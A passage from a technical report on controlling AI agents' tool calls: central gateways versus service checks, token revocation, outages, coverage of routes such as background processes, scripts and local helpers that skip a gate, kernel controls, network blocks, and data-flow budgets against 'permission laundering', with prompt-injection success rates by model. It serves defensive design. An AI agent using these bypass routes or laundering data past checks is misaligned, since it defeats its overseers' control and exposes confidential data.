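| Connection checks, prompts approved | 11 | 7 | 0 | 24 of 25 |
| Connection checks, high-risk prompts declined | 3 | 14 | 1 | 14 of 25 |
| Central runtime (HCP) | 0 | 18 | 0 | 25 of 25 |
| Gateway and service | 0 | 18 | 0 | 25 of 25 |

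This test did not use a language model. A script issued each forbidden request directly, so the results show how the checks respond to such requests but not how often an agent would make them.

The middle rows show why a gate needs grants as well as prompts. Declining the high-risk prompts stopped most of the attacks, but it also blocked 11 legitimate workflows. Two of the three attacks that still succeeded revealed tool catalogue entries that the caller wasn't supposed to see, and neither triggered a prompt. The configuration with approved prompts failed one legitimate workflow because its service checked only who owned a note and didn't recognise the caller's valid grant to read someone else's. The service had access to the note's state but lacked the information that access had been delegated.

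Liu also found that both strong designs logged enough about all 18 attacks. The gateway-and-service design kept an adequate record of all 25 legitimate workflows, but HCP did so for only 21, because it didn't write a detailed authorisation record for some ordinary successful requests. A central runtime doesn't guarantee a fuller log, because completeness depends more on what each part records than on where it runs.

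The equal scores show that this protection does not require a central runtime. They are much weaker evidence about which design is better, because Liu built the second design to satisfy the same eight invariants, gave both designs the same grants and data labels, and chose attacks that test those invariants. Two correct programs should score the same under those conditions. In a separate test with live models, both designs also applied their grants without error, in 484 and 528 calls.

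Both systems and the attacks come from the same paper, and Liu is its only listed author. If Liu misunderstood a rule or overlooked an attack, the mistake could be in both systems and in the test. The comparison would be more convincing if a different team built each system and a third team wrote the attacks.

Liu's test also lacked the problems that usually distinguish central from distributed designs. One person wrote all of the checks, whereas the company's five services would come from different suppliers, with different bugs and release dates. The test had no outages and no outdated copies of the policy. Liu also acknowledges that the record of used approvals exists within a single process. If the company ran two copies of a gateway to share the load, and each kept its own record, a release manager's single approval could deploy version 7.3 once through each copy. Preventing this takes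 a shared record or a final check in the deployment tool.

### How much time a check adds

Speed was once a good reason to avoid a remote check on every operation. With agents, the model takes so long to propose a call that the check hardly matters:

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Liu's gateway-and-service design, added to a file copy | 0.03 and 0.10 ms in two runs |
| Liu's central runtime, added to the same copy | 0.26 and 0.31 ms in two runs |
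| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AgentCap, issuing a token | 0.067 ms |
| AgentCap, verifying a token | 0.080 ms |
| AgentCap, a three-level delegation chain | 0.151 ms |
| *AIP*, verifying a compact token | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
| Pang and colleagues' Zanzibar, typical check | About 3 ms |
| Zanzibar, slowest check in a thousand | About 93 ms |
| One request to a GPT model in Liu's live test | 4,600 ms |

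The figures for Liu, AgentCap and the model are medians. Zanzibar's are peaks over a week of real traffic, for checks that could use slightly out-of-date permissions. Even Liu's slower result, 0.31 ms, is less than 0.01% of the model's 4.6 seconds. *AIP* measured its overhead at 0.086% of total time in a multi-agent deployment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These figures can't be used to rank the systems because they were measured differently. Liu ran everything on one machine, and AgentCap's figures cover only its own processing, so neither includes the network time to reach a remote gateway. Zanzibar's figures come from a production system spread over many locations, but Google measured them at the server, which leaves out the network time between the client and Zanzibar. A company can therefore expect a remote gate to take milliseconds, which would still be short compared with the time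 the model takes.

The delay can matter when a single call leads to many checks. If the agent searches the tracker and a gate checks 200 tickets one after another, at 3 ms each, the search takes an extra 0.6 seconds. Pang and colleagues designed Zanzibar to handle such searches. It reduces the delay by sharing results between similar checks and evaluating the parts of each check in parallel.

Memory growth may be a more noticeable drawback. After 1,000 workflows, HCP held 10,003 audit entries and its memory use had grown by 7.7 MB, compared with 0.7 MB for both the gateway-and-service design and the setup with no gate. If HCP's memory use kept growing at that rate, a million workflows would add about 7.7 GB. Liu notes that a real deployment would have to delete old records or move them elsewhere, which the prototype doesn't do.

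### Calls that still work after revocation

A service that verifies tokens offline, by checking only the signature and the expiry time, keeps accepting a revoked token until it expires. It wrongly accepts more calls when tokens last longer and when the agent makes calls more often.

Suppose the agent makes one call every five seconds, or 12 per minute, and renews its token whenever the old one expires. The company revokes Ines's access, and the issuer stops giving the agent new tokens for her. In the worst case, the issuer signed the last token just before the revocation. If the agent makes *c* calls per minute and a token lasts *T* minutes, the service accepts up to *c* × *T* more calls. If the revocation comes at a random point in the token's life, the average is half of that:

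| Token lifetime | Most calls accepted after revocation | Average | Tokens needed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 720 | 360 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 60 | 30 | 12 |
| 30 seconds | 6 | 3 | 120 |

The last row uses the lifetime from AgentCap's sample rule for bank transfers, but AgentCap does better than that row because its gateway also checks for revocation.

Delegation doesn't lengthen the delay if a sub-agent's token can't outlast its parent's, as in AgentCap. CoSAI's *Who's Minding the Agent* says that revoking a delegation at any point should also automatically invalidate everything that follows from it, as it does in AgentCap. But an offline service would keep accepting the sub-agent's token until it expired.

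Short token lifetimes make agents more vulnerable to outages. If the token issuer goes down, an agent with a new one-hour token can work for another hour, but an agent with a 30-second token has to stop almost at once. A company that shortens token lifetimes to cut off revoked users sooner will therefore also cut off legitimate users sooner during an outage.

The company can choose different delays for different actions, however. Reading public documentation with a five-minute-old permission does little harm, so the documentation repository could check tokens offline. A deployment is rare and serious enough to justify a lookup every time. For actions between these two, the company could send every service an updated list of revoked tokens every ten seconds. The agent could then make about two more calls after a revocation if the list arrives. Each service also needs a rule for how old a list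 it will accept, in case an update doesn't arrive.

### When the gate is down

A gateway that is available 99.9% of the time is down for 0.1% of the year:

0.001 × 365 × 24 hours = 8.76 hours.

If the gateway fails closed, the maintenance agent cannot act through it for almost nine hours a year. If the gateway also needs a separate decision service and an identity provider, each available 99.9% of the time and failing independently, all three are up 99.7% of the time (0.999³), and the expected downtime rises to about 26 hours a year.

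Local checks avoid a shared outage only if they don't depend on the same service. If the checks for all five components use the same staff directory, the directory is still a single point of failure. Suppose instead that each component has its own checking service, again with 99.9% availability, and that the services fail independently. All five would almost never fail together, so the agent could nearly always do something. But at least one would be down for about 44 hours a year, which is worse than a single central service for a task that needs all five. Checks that run inside a tool service's own program add less downtime, because they mostly fail when the tool would be unavailable anyway.

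If the gateway fails open, the agent keeps working but its calls go unchecked. At 12 calls per minute, an agent that ran all year would make about 6,300 unchecked calls during the gateway's 8.76 hours of downtime. An attacker who can make the gateway fail by flooding it with requests could also choose when to bypass the policy.

Published guidance mostly favours failing closed. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification, lists it as the default for every component. CoSAI describes a narrower case, in which a system verifies that an agent is running the expected model and code, and blocks it from high-impact actions if either has changed. That rule applies when a check has run and found a problem. The company still has to decide whether to block the agent in the same way when the gate is unreachable.

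Pang and colleagues made high availability a goal for Zanzibar because they assumed that a service would have to deny its users access without an explicit answer from it. Zanzibar's availability stayed above 99.999% over three years, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. But this measure counts most answers as successful if they arrive within five seconds, so a gateway that gave up after one second would experience more failures than this figure suggests.

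Failing closed can also leave a task half finished. For example, an agent might switch the billing system to maintenance mode and then be unable to switch it back because the gate has gone down. The agent's requests are correctly refused, but customers can't pay. The company needs a way for an engineer to finish such a task by hand, using their own credentials.

Saving a recent copy of the rules can shorten the outage. Zanzibar's servers can keep answering requests when they lose contact with the storage that holds their rules, because each has already loaded a recent version. A gate could likewise use a saved copy of the policy for up to five minutes, allowing reads under it but refusing refunds and deployments. Revoked read access could then last up to five more minutes, a delay the company may already have accepted.

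### A current gateway from Google Cloud

Agent Gateway is a Google Cloud product that enforces policies on an agent's traffic at one central point. It can make simple decisions itself and pass others to separate services. Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions* describes three of these services. Identity-Aware Proxy controls who has access, Model Armor screens content for dangers such as prompt injection, and customers can connect their own decision engine.

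The built-in rules can allow or deny MCP tools by name. For example, a rule might allow only `get_weather` and `get_location`. To distinguish a note to Ines's team from a leak to the partners' channel, the company could connect its own engine, which can receive the full content of the request.

Every sample configuration for these outside services sets `failOpen` to false and the time limit to one second. With those settings, a decision service that takes longer than a second should have the same effect as a broken one, so the company would need to monitor the service's response time as well as whether it is running. Identity-Aware Proxy customers can first try a policy in a dry-run mode that doesn't enforce it.

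Splitting enforcement from decisions creates a new connection to protect. When Agent Gateway contacts a customer's own engine, it encrypts the traffic but doesn't verify the engine's certificate, so an attacker who redirected the connection might answer "allow" to every request. Google Cloud therefore tells customers to keep the engine inside their private network.

The order in which checks run can also cause errors. A customer's engine may change a request as well as approve or block it, and Google Cloud doesn't guarantee the order in which several custom policies of the same type run. Suppose one engine replaces the channel name `#billing-updates` with the identifier of the channel it now leads to, and another checks whether outsiders can read that channel. If the second engine runs first, it checks the old name. The company can avoid this by putting both steps in one engine. Google Cloud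 recommends a single engine where one can do several jobs, because this can reduce delay.

A mistake in a central rule can affect every agent at once. According to Google Cloud, an "allow" rule that lists the permitted tools but omits the protocol's basic messages prevents agents from establishing an MCP session. This mistake fails safely, and somebody will notice it within minutes. A rule that allows too much can affect just as many agents and may go unnoticed for much longer.

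The company could use such a gateway and still keep checks in its services. For the billing deployment, the gateway would identify Ines and the agent, apply the company's policy and confirm that a release manager had approved version 7.3. The deployment tool would then check that nobody had withdrawn that version. It would mark the approval as used in the same operation that starts the deployment, so two copies of the gateway could no longer use one approval twice. This arrangement refuses more calls than either check would alone, including some legitimate ones when one side has outdated information. A call that the gateway allows and the service refuses should raise an alert, because the service may have newer information about its resource, or one of the two may be using an old list.

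## Which actions reach the gate

A gateway or a tool service can only allow or block calls that reach it. Coverage is the share of an agent's possible routes to a given effect that pass through an enforcement point. Suppose the maintenance agent has four ways to deploy a new version of the billing system: the deployment tool behind the gateway, a shell command, a background process that an earlier command started, and a sub-agent with its own connection to the deployment tool. If the gateway checks only the first route, its coverage for deployments is one in four.

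*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) calls an action "checked" if its route crosses an enforcement point, whatever the gate then decides. Coverage therefore doesn't measure whether the gate's decisions are correct. A gateway on all four routes would have complete coverage even if a badly written rule let version 7.3 through without a release manager's approval.

Coverage also counts routes rather than traffic. Suppose an agent can deploy code by four routes, and the gateway checks only the deployment tool. If the agent uses that tool for 99 deployments out of 100, the gateway checks 99% of deployments but covers only a quarter of the routes. The route count is the better warning, because injected text can steer the agent to a route that nobody normally uses. But it doesn't measure risk, since closing three routes achieves little if the agent can still do everything through the fourth.

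*CONTINUITY* (2026), which describes signed permits for agent actions, includes a test case that is meant to fail. The test software has a direct route that skips the permit checks, so the protected effect still happens even though every check on the normal route works correctly. To avoid this, a company has to list every interface that can produce each effect, such as "deploy" or "post", and put a compatible check on all of them. Yu (2026), in *Metis*, similarly argues that a gate must report which routes to an effect it checks, because two tools with the same effect may pass through different checks.

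### Fifteen paths to an effect

guardscope is a framework for finding out which of an agent's actions a given control checks. Toyoda and colleagues began by listing the paths that an action can take from the model's output to its effect. They found 15, in nine families:

| Family | Path | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-process | In-process tool | A function adds up invoice lines in memory |
| | Direct operation | The harness itself writes a file |
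| Spawned processes | Subprocess | A test finishes before the tool call returns |
| | Background process | A test server keeps running after the call returns |
| Network egress | Direct connection | A script downloads a software package |
| | Local intermediary | A script uses a helper program on the same machine, which may pass data on |
| Remote tool-server call | HTTP call | The harness calls `post_message` on the chat server |
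| Local tool-server call | Standard input and output | The harness starts a documentation server and calls it |
| | Other local transport | The harness reaches the same server through a local socket |
| Nested tool-server call | Wrapped call | One tool's code calls a second tool server |
| Delegation | Sub-agent | A search agent looks for the rounding code |
| Deferred execution | Scheduler or daemon | A report runs every night |
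| Non-dispatch channels | Output used directly | The harness turns the model's text into file edits without a tool call |
| | Other protocol operation | The harness reads a stored prompt from an MCP server |
| | Reverse request | A tool server sends a request back to the harness |

A gate's check on a tool call covers any subprocess that ends within that call, but a background process can do more work an hour later, when there is no new call for the gate to check.

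The researchers and two AI models proposed lists separately, reviewed one another's proposals and agreed on this one. That makes it a useful checklist, but there may be more than 15 paths.

### What each placement checks

Toyoda and colleagues then worked out what would happen on each path under eight placements. "Checked" is defined above. "Bypassed" means the route crosses neither an enforcement point nor a block, so the action takes effect without a policy decision. "Prevented" means something outside the policy, such as a firewall, blocks the route. Other outcomes depend on how the company connects its components. For example, a sub-agent may or may not inherit the main agent's checks.

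Three of the placements put a gateway in front of the tool servers, and three put checks in the agent's own software. There the usual place is the dispatcher, the part of the harness that receives each tool call and starts the tool. The last placement is the operating-system kernel, the core program that other programs have to call to open a file, start a process or use the network. Adding up the outcomes for each placement gives this table:

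| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Depends on set-up | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Plain gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Gateway, with direct outbound connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers routed through the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness permissions | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness permissions and a plain gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
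| Policy engine in the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A plain gateway checks only HTTP calls to remote tool servers, because nothing else passes through it. Harness permissions also check in-process tools, subprocesses and both kinds of call to local tool servers. A kernel-level control misses only in-process tools whose effects stay in memory, but it checks scheduled jobs only if it monitors the operations they eventually perform.

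Actions can take five paths that avoid every check outside the kernel: direct operations, local intermediaries, scheduled jobs, background processes and reverse requests. The researchers classified existing products, mostly from documentation or source code, and found that the largest group was gateways, which have the narrowest coverage.

The matrix may understate what some harnesses check. Toyoda and colleagues say that harness permissions don't check direct operations, and they give Claude Code's tools for reading, writing and editing files as examples. But according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code evaluates its permission rules before any tool runs, including the tools for reading and editing files. The matrix fits better where the harness opens a file without first dispatching a call. A company should therefore test its own harness before relying on the matrix.

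### Checking the gate's log against the kernel

To measure coverage, guardscope runs a real harness and a real control and compares the control's log with an independent record:

1. It starts the harness and the control and loads the policy.
2. It issues one action that the policy must refuse. The test proceeds only if the control refuses the action and records the refusal.
3. It replays 15 fixed actions through the harness. No language model takes part, so every run contains the same actions.
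4. A separate sensor, Tracee, records what the host's kernel does throughout.
5. guardscope matches the two records and classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented.

The opening refusal matters because a gateway can start up before it enforces anything. If the test began too early, guardscope would count actions that the gateway normally checks as bypassed. The sensor matters because a control's own log may be wrong or incomplete. When a control reports a refusal, guardscope checks the kernel record for any trace of the action. If the effect took place anyway, guardscope reports that the refusal failed.

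The kernel record is an imperfect ground truth because it contains no message contents and doesn't identify the tool behind an operation. As a result, guardscope has to match many operations by their target, such as a particular file or address. This works in a test with known targets but would be harder on a busy company machine, where unrelated programs use the same files and services.

Toyoda and colleagues used a harness called Pi for the main runs, with the enforcement module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as the gateway. For the kernel placement they used ActPlane, a tool that enforces agent policies in the Linux kernel. The 15 actions comprised seven calls to tool servers, two direct network actions, and six that wrote files, started processes or accessed credentials:

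| Placement | Tool-server calls (7) | Direct network (2) | Files, processes and credentials (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gateway | Checked over HTTP only | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Gateway, outbound connections blocked | Checked over HTTP only | Prevented | Bypassed |
| The same, with local servers routed through it | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
| Harness permissions or in-process engine | Checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
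| ActPlane in the kernel | Bypassed | One checked, one bypassed | Checked |

The plain gateway produced the same counts with a second harness, OpenClaw, so that result doesn't depend on one harness's code.

These actions used only four of the 15 paths: direct operations, direct connections, HTTP calls and calls over standard input and output. The other 11 rows of the matrix are based only on reasoning, including every outcome that depends on the set-up. One of those rows is the harness's check on subprocesses. The runs did start processes, but the check never ran on them, apparently because they counted as direct operations.

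ActPlane also fell well short of the figure for its position. In principle, the kernel can check all four of the tested paths. ActPlane checked seven of the 15 actions, including every direct operation and one of the two network actions, but none of the seven tool-server calls. A kernel control receives only the events for which its developers have installed a hook, which is code that runs when a given event occurs. The 13 paths are therefore an upper bound, and a buyer needs to know which hooks the product has.

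The ActPlane result comes from one version of the tool, whose programs loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers tried. ActPlane checked seven actions, allowing six and blocking one. This shows it can enforce a rule, but one blocked action is very little evidence of how well it does so.

### What the kernel can't distinguish

A gateway can tell a progress note to Ines's team from a leak to the partners' channel by the call's arguments. At the kernel, both may look like the same program opening a connection to the same chat service. The guardscope analysis describes this as a trade-off between the number of paths a placement checks and what it can inspect on each:

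| Placement | What the check can inspect | Unrelated activity in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Contents and headers of each tool request | Little |
| Harness permissions | Tool name, arguments and session | Little |
| Kernel | Files, network addresses and the history of processes | Much, because other programs share the kernel |

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agent actions, accepts kernel checks for fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on one address or file. It doesn't accept them alone for decisions that depend on context, because the kernel has no access to the user's request or to what the agent did earlier in the session. Suppliers cannot claim to meet the specification with kernel monitoring alone.

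How much this matters depends on the rules a company wants to enforce. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined instruction files from 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 statements that told an agent what to do or avoid. A control that watches kernel events could in principle enforce about 45% of them, such as a ban on changing a certain folder. Enforcing another 38% would require the contents of a file, and the remaining 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style.

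Even the enforceable rules often need translation. "Run the full test suite before committing" can't become a kernel rule until someone works out which command runs the suite. ActPlane lets the agent write that rule because the agent has already read the repository. A hijacked agent could write a useless rule, so ActPlane loads the company's own rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add to them but not weaken them.

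A control in the kernel can detect many more violations than one that examines tool calls, provided it has hooks for the relevant actions. Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 114 violations of 38 rules about coding work. It detected 77.2% of them, compared with 34–40% for three systems that examine tool calls. Most of the difference came from violations that happened inside a script or another program, where the tool-call systems detected few or none.

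The mix of violations favoured ActPlane, since two of the three for each rule used an indirect route and only one used a direct tool call. An agent that seldom runs scripts would benefit less. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of 76 harmless sequences, 17 times because a model had written too broad a rule. The tool-call systems made 24 to 28 wrong interventions.

This result is consistent with ActPlane's poor coverage in the guardscope runs. Zheng and colleagues tested rules about commands, files and builds, which produce the events ActPlane monitors, whereas nearly half of the guardscope actions were calls to tool servers. The checks slowed whole tasks modestly. Replayed agent work took 1.9% longer with 32 rules loaded, and building the Linux kernel took at most 8.4% longer with up to 100 rules. Some single operations slowed far more. With 100 rules, opening a file took 13.4 microseconds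 instead of 0.58.

A kernel refusal can also be hard for the agent to interpret, because by default the program receives only a generic error. The agent may then keep trying. When ActPlane explained which rule had stopped the action, the agent went on to comply after 97.7% of detected violations, compared with 31.4% without an explanation.

Another approach supplies the missing context to the kernel check. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that intercepts each system call before the kernel runs it. If a prepared profile doesn't cover the call, a language model receives the user's task and the current tool call, and judges whether the operation is necessary and safe. The system could then allow a file access while the agent repairs the tax rounding but block the same access while it edits the documentation.

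This is less certain than a fixed rule, because a model makes the decision and hostile text may influence it. AgentBouncer also stores each answer for the rest of the run, and the model can extend a permission from one file to everything in its parent folder. This saves time, but one wrong approval could give the agent access to the whole folder.

### Adding a second control

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls outside the kernel adds information for decisions but no coverage. For the five paths that none of those controls checks, this must be true. For the other paths, their own matrix suggests that the conclusion is too strong. Taking the better outcome on each path gives these totals:

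| Combination | Checked | Prevented | Depends on set-up | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness permissions alone | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| With a plain gateway | 5 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| With a gateway for all tool servers and outbound connections blocked | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| With full kernel coverage | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second row differs from the published matrix, which lists nine bypassed paths for harness permissions with a plain gateway. The matrix lists wrapped calls and other protocol operations as checkable by a plain gateway in some set-ups, but as bypassed once harness permissions are added. Adding those permissions should not stop the gateway from checking a request that still passes through it.

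The third row shows what a company can achieve in practice if it can't install a kernel control. Combining a gateway for all tool servers, an outbound network block and harness permissions leaves five paths certainly open, compared with seven or nine for either side alone. Much of that improvement comes from the network block and from connections that the company has to set up correctly, so the number of products it buys is a poor guide to how many paths it closes.

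Harness permissions and a kernel control are a better match, because each checks actions that the other tends to miss. In the guardscope runs, the harness checked the seven tool-server calls and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15 if neither interfered with the other. Nobody ran that combination, and the last row of the table assumes hooks that ActPlane didn't have.

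A second control can be useful even if it covers no new path. If the harness and the gateway both examine the call that posts to the partners' channel, one can still block the message when the other's policy contains a mistake. This makes enforcement more reliable on a route the company already covers, but it doesn't help with the deployment that starts from a background process.

### Blocking outbound network access

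A firewall can make a gate harder to avoid without evaluating an agent's actions. In the guardscope runs, the gateway checked the same calls with and without a block on direct outbound connections. The kernel record confirmed that both direct network actions failed with the block in place. The block made no policy decision about either action, so it would have stopped a useful download as well as a leak.

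The company could run the maintenance agent's harness on a machine that can reach only the model's provider and the gateway. The gateway would contact the remote components. If a script tried to post directly in the chat service, the connection would fail before the message left the machine. This works well with a gate that holds the real credentials, because a script that found an old password would still have no connection to use it on.

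But agents often need other destinations, and each one weakens the arrangement. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data leave. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox allows or blocks requests by host name and doesn't inspect encrypted contents, so the company still needs the gate to distinguish between two repositories on the same host.

A network block also applies only to the processes it encloses. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands and the processes they start, but not MCP servers or hooks (programs that users attach to events in the harness). The built-in file tools also run outside the sandbox, where permission rules control them. A container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program can enclose the whole Claude Code process, including tool servers that run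 on the same machine.

GitHub documents a similar limit for the firewall around its Copilot cloud agent. The firewall applies to processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, but not to MCP servers or the configured set-up steps. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the proposed code change with the address and the command responsible, so the reviewer sees the attempt alongside the agent's work.

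Local tool servers need their own restrictions because a permitted call can start harmful code inside the server. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a map server that appears harmless but contacts an address unrelated to the map service. A gateway would approve the map lookup because the call is ordinary. AgentBound runs each MCP server in a sandbox with only the files, network access and secrets on a declared list, so the unexpected connection fails.

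The declared lists are hard to get right. Bühler and colleagues generated them automatically from source code and sent 96 to the servers' developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% of the lists correct as written. The rest needed changes, and a list that is too broad leaves a server with access it doesn't need. AgentBound added 0.6 milliseconds on average. It can't stop a server from misusing access that its list permits, for example by sending a customer's address to a map service it has to contact anyway.

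Anthropic advises restricting both file and network access, because an agent that can change system files may be able to give itself network access, and an agent with open network access can send out any file it can read. The firewall's settings, like the gate's policy, should therefore be stored outside every folder the agent can write to.

Finally, the block has to be running. According to Anthropic, if Claude Code's built-in sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, though a setting makes it stop instead. The separate sandbox program can start without a settings file, and then blocks the network and most writes. Anthropic cautions that a clean start doesn't prove that the user's settings have loaded. The company can borrow guardscope's opening test by sending a harmless request to a forbidden address after every change to the agent's machine,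 and starting the agent only if the request fails and the refusal appears in the log.

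## Permitted calls that combine into a forbidden transfer

A gate that checks every call can still let data go where it shouldn't. Suppose Ines asks the maintenance agent to fix ticket 412 and announce the fix in `#all-staff`, a channel that everyone at the company reads. A comment on ticket 412 mentions ticket 398, an earlier complaint about the same rounding error. Ticket 398 is confidential because the customer pasted bank details into it. The agent makes two calls:

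1. It reads ticket 398. The policy allows this because Ines is on the billing team, which may read confidential tickets.
2. It posts a summary of both tickets, including the bank details, in `#all-staff`. The policy allows this because the company lets the agent announce fixes there, and the channel has no outside readers.

The company doesn't want bank details in `#all-staff`, but the gate checks the post's channel and has no record of where the text came from. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "permission laundering", and it doesn't require an attacker. In the paper's example, a user asks for an executive summary, and the agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. Every call is permitted, but the salaries were for internal use only.

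### Forbidding two permissions together

One remedy is to stop an agent from holding certain permissions together in the same session. AgentCap, which issues a short-lived token for each permission, lets a policy sort permissions into groups and forbid combinations of them. The company could put "read confidential tickets" in one group and "post to all staff" in another. Once the agent had a token for ticket 398, AgentCap would not issue it one for `#all-staff`.

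Whether the rule blocks this transfer depends on what counts as holding a permission. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao apply the rule to capabilities "already held in that session". A token may last only 30 seconds, but the text of ticket 398 stays in the model's context for much longer. If an expired token no longer counts as held, the agent could wait 30 seconds and then post the bank details. To prevent this, the gate would need to keep a record that the agent had read the ticket after the token expired.

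The rule also blocks harmless work. After reading ticket 398, the agent can't post "The rounding error is fixed". If it posts first, it can't open ticket 398 while it holds the posting token, even though reading a ticket after posting leaks nothing.

Dangerous pairs of permissions are easy to overlook when there are many tools. AgentCap's analyser checks the policy before deployment and lists the permissions an agent could hold at once. It flags pairs that combine sensitive data with an outside channel, and it reports legitimate workflows that the rules make impossible. In the paper's banking policy, it found a permission that conflicting rules made impossible to obtain.

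Rules can also depend on the order of calls. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes a database query followed by an update to a GitHub project. The paper's system allows each call separately but denies the sequence, because database records would flow to an outside service.

Ravindran and Deochake tested 20 scenarios, 12 with single calls and eight with sequences of calls. The full rules decided all 20 correctly. A version without the rules about combinations still judged the single calls correctly but allowed four sequences that it should have denied. Because the same people designed the scenarios and the rules together, the perfect score is weak evidence of how the rules would handle unfamiliar workflows. The four errors are more informative because they show that correct rules for single calls don't cover sequences.

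### Checking where an argument came from

Another remedy is AgentCap's source check, which rejects a protected argument, such as a refund's account number, if it came only from untrusted text. AgentCap records which values each source supplies during the task, and the policy's author marks the user's instruction as trusted.

Suppose the company protects the `channel` argument of `post_message`. AgentCap then refuses a post if the channel name comes only from a stranger's comment. But Ines named `#all-staff` in her request, so the announcement passes the check with the bank details in it. The check doesn't prevent this leak because it protects integrity (what may influence an action), not confidentiality (who may learn the data).

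Protecting the `message` argument as well probably wouldn't help. The agent writes most messages itself, drawing on several sources, so a message would rarely match a recorded value.

This method can also refuse harmless requests, such as a refund to a new account that the real customer gave only in a comment. For refunds, the company may want the delay this causes.

### Limiting the session after a sensitive read

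A simpler rule is to restrict the whole session once the agent has read something sensitive. After the agent opens ticket 398, the gate could refuse every post outside the billing team's channel until the session ends. AWS's Dogwood language suits this because its rules can check earlier calls.

The gate doesn't have to work out what a message contains, so rewording the bank details doesn't get them past it. But it also refuses "The rounding error is fixed", which contains nothing from ticket 398. If the agent works on many tickets in one long session, one confidential ticket could stop it from making announcements all day.

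Tether, the system that runs shell commands in a disposable copy of the files, reduces this problem by labelling files and the agent's working memory separately. When the agent reads a sensitive file, Tether adds the file's label to the memory's label, and anything the agent writes afterwards also gets that label. When the agent copies a file without displaying it, Tether labels only the copy. The agent could copy an attachment from ticket 398 into a protected folder and still post the announcement, as long as it never read the attachment.

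Tether can wrongly treat the agent as having read a file. Sistla and colleagues found that 17 of the 74 harmless runs it blocked involved reads of secret or sensitive files. For example, commands that search the whole disk open every file they pass. Tether treated the files' contents as having reached the agent and blocked later actions.

### A budget for each value

ChainCaps, published in May 2026, attaches a budget to each piece of data. The budget is the set of destinations the data may still reach. Each destination combines an operation with a limit on where it may happen, such as "post, in `#billing-team`" or "write, in this folder". ChainCaps runs as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, so neither the agent nor the servers have to change.

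When data first enters from a source, ChainCaps gives it the budget that the company has set for that source. If a tool *t* then combines the values *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the output's budget is

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ).

Pass(*t*) is an upper limit that the tool's manifest sets for its outputs. The symbol ∩ means intersection, so the output may go only to destinations that appear in all of these sets.

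Take a summary that combines salary data with public news. The user may view the salaries but not send them anywhere, while the news may be displayed or sent over the web. Suppose the summarising tool adds no limit of its own:

*B*(salaries) = {display}

*B*(news) = {display, send}

Pass(summarise) = {display, send}

*B*(summary) = {display, send} ∩ {display} ∩ {display, send} = {display}

ChainCaps shows the summary to the user and blocks any attempt to send it. Adding more public news doesn't lift the block, because an intersection can only remove destinations.

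The calculation for the two tickets is similar. Suppose text from ticket 398 may go to Ines or to `#billing-team`, and text from ticket 412 may go to Ines, `#billing-team` or `#all-staff`. If the summarising tool adds no limit, the summary's budget is {Ines, `#billing-team`}. The agent can post the summary in `#billing-team`, but ChainCaps refuses the post in `#all-staff`.

Jiang and colleagues prove that this holds for chains of any length. Each output's budget is contained in the budgets of its inputs, which are in turn contained in the budgets of the original sources. ChainCaps therefore allows a transfer only if every source that contributed to it allowed that destination from the start. The exception is a signed, single-use token that releases one particular request. The company could use one to let someone approve a summary after removing the bank details.

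Simpler systems give each value one label, such as "public" or "secret". That works when the labels form a single scale, but text from ticket 398 might be allowed in one channel and not another, while other data might have the opposite limits. Five independent destinations give 2⁵ = 32 combinations of permissions, so an exact label system needs 32 labels, whereas a budget needs only five yes-or-no entries.

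The main difficulty is that the agent usually writes the summary itself, and ChainCaps can't tell which parts of the model's context influenced a sentence. It therefore keeps one budget for the whole context, narrows it whenever new data arrives, and applies it to everything the model writes. Once the agent has read ticket 398, it can't post even "The rounding error is fixed" to `#all-staff`. The separate budgets are still useful for data that tools pass along without the model reading it, but for the model's own text ChainCaps works much like a session limit.

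This caution does stop some leaks. When Jiang and colleagues removed context tracking in a test on 163 recorded runs, the share of attacks that ChainCaps blocked fell by seven percentage points.

### How ChainCaps performed

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 legitimate tasks, running each three times. They counted an attack as successful if restricted data reached a destination outside its source's budget or was used to authorise an action there.

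| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Legitimate tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0% | 96% |

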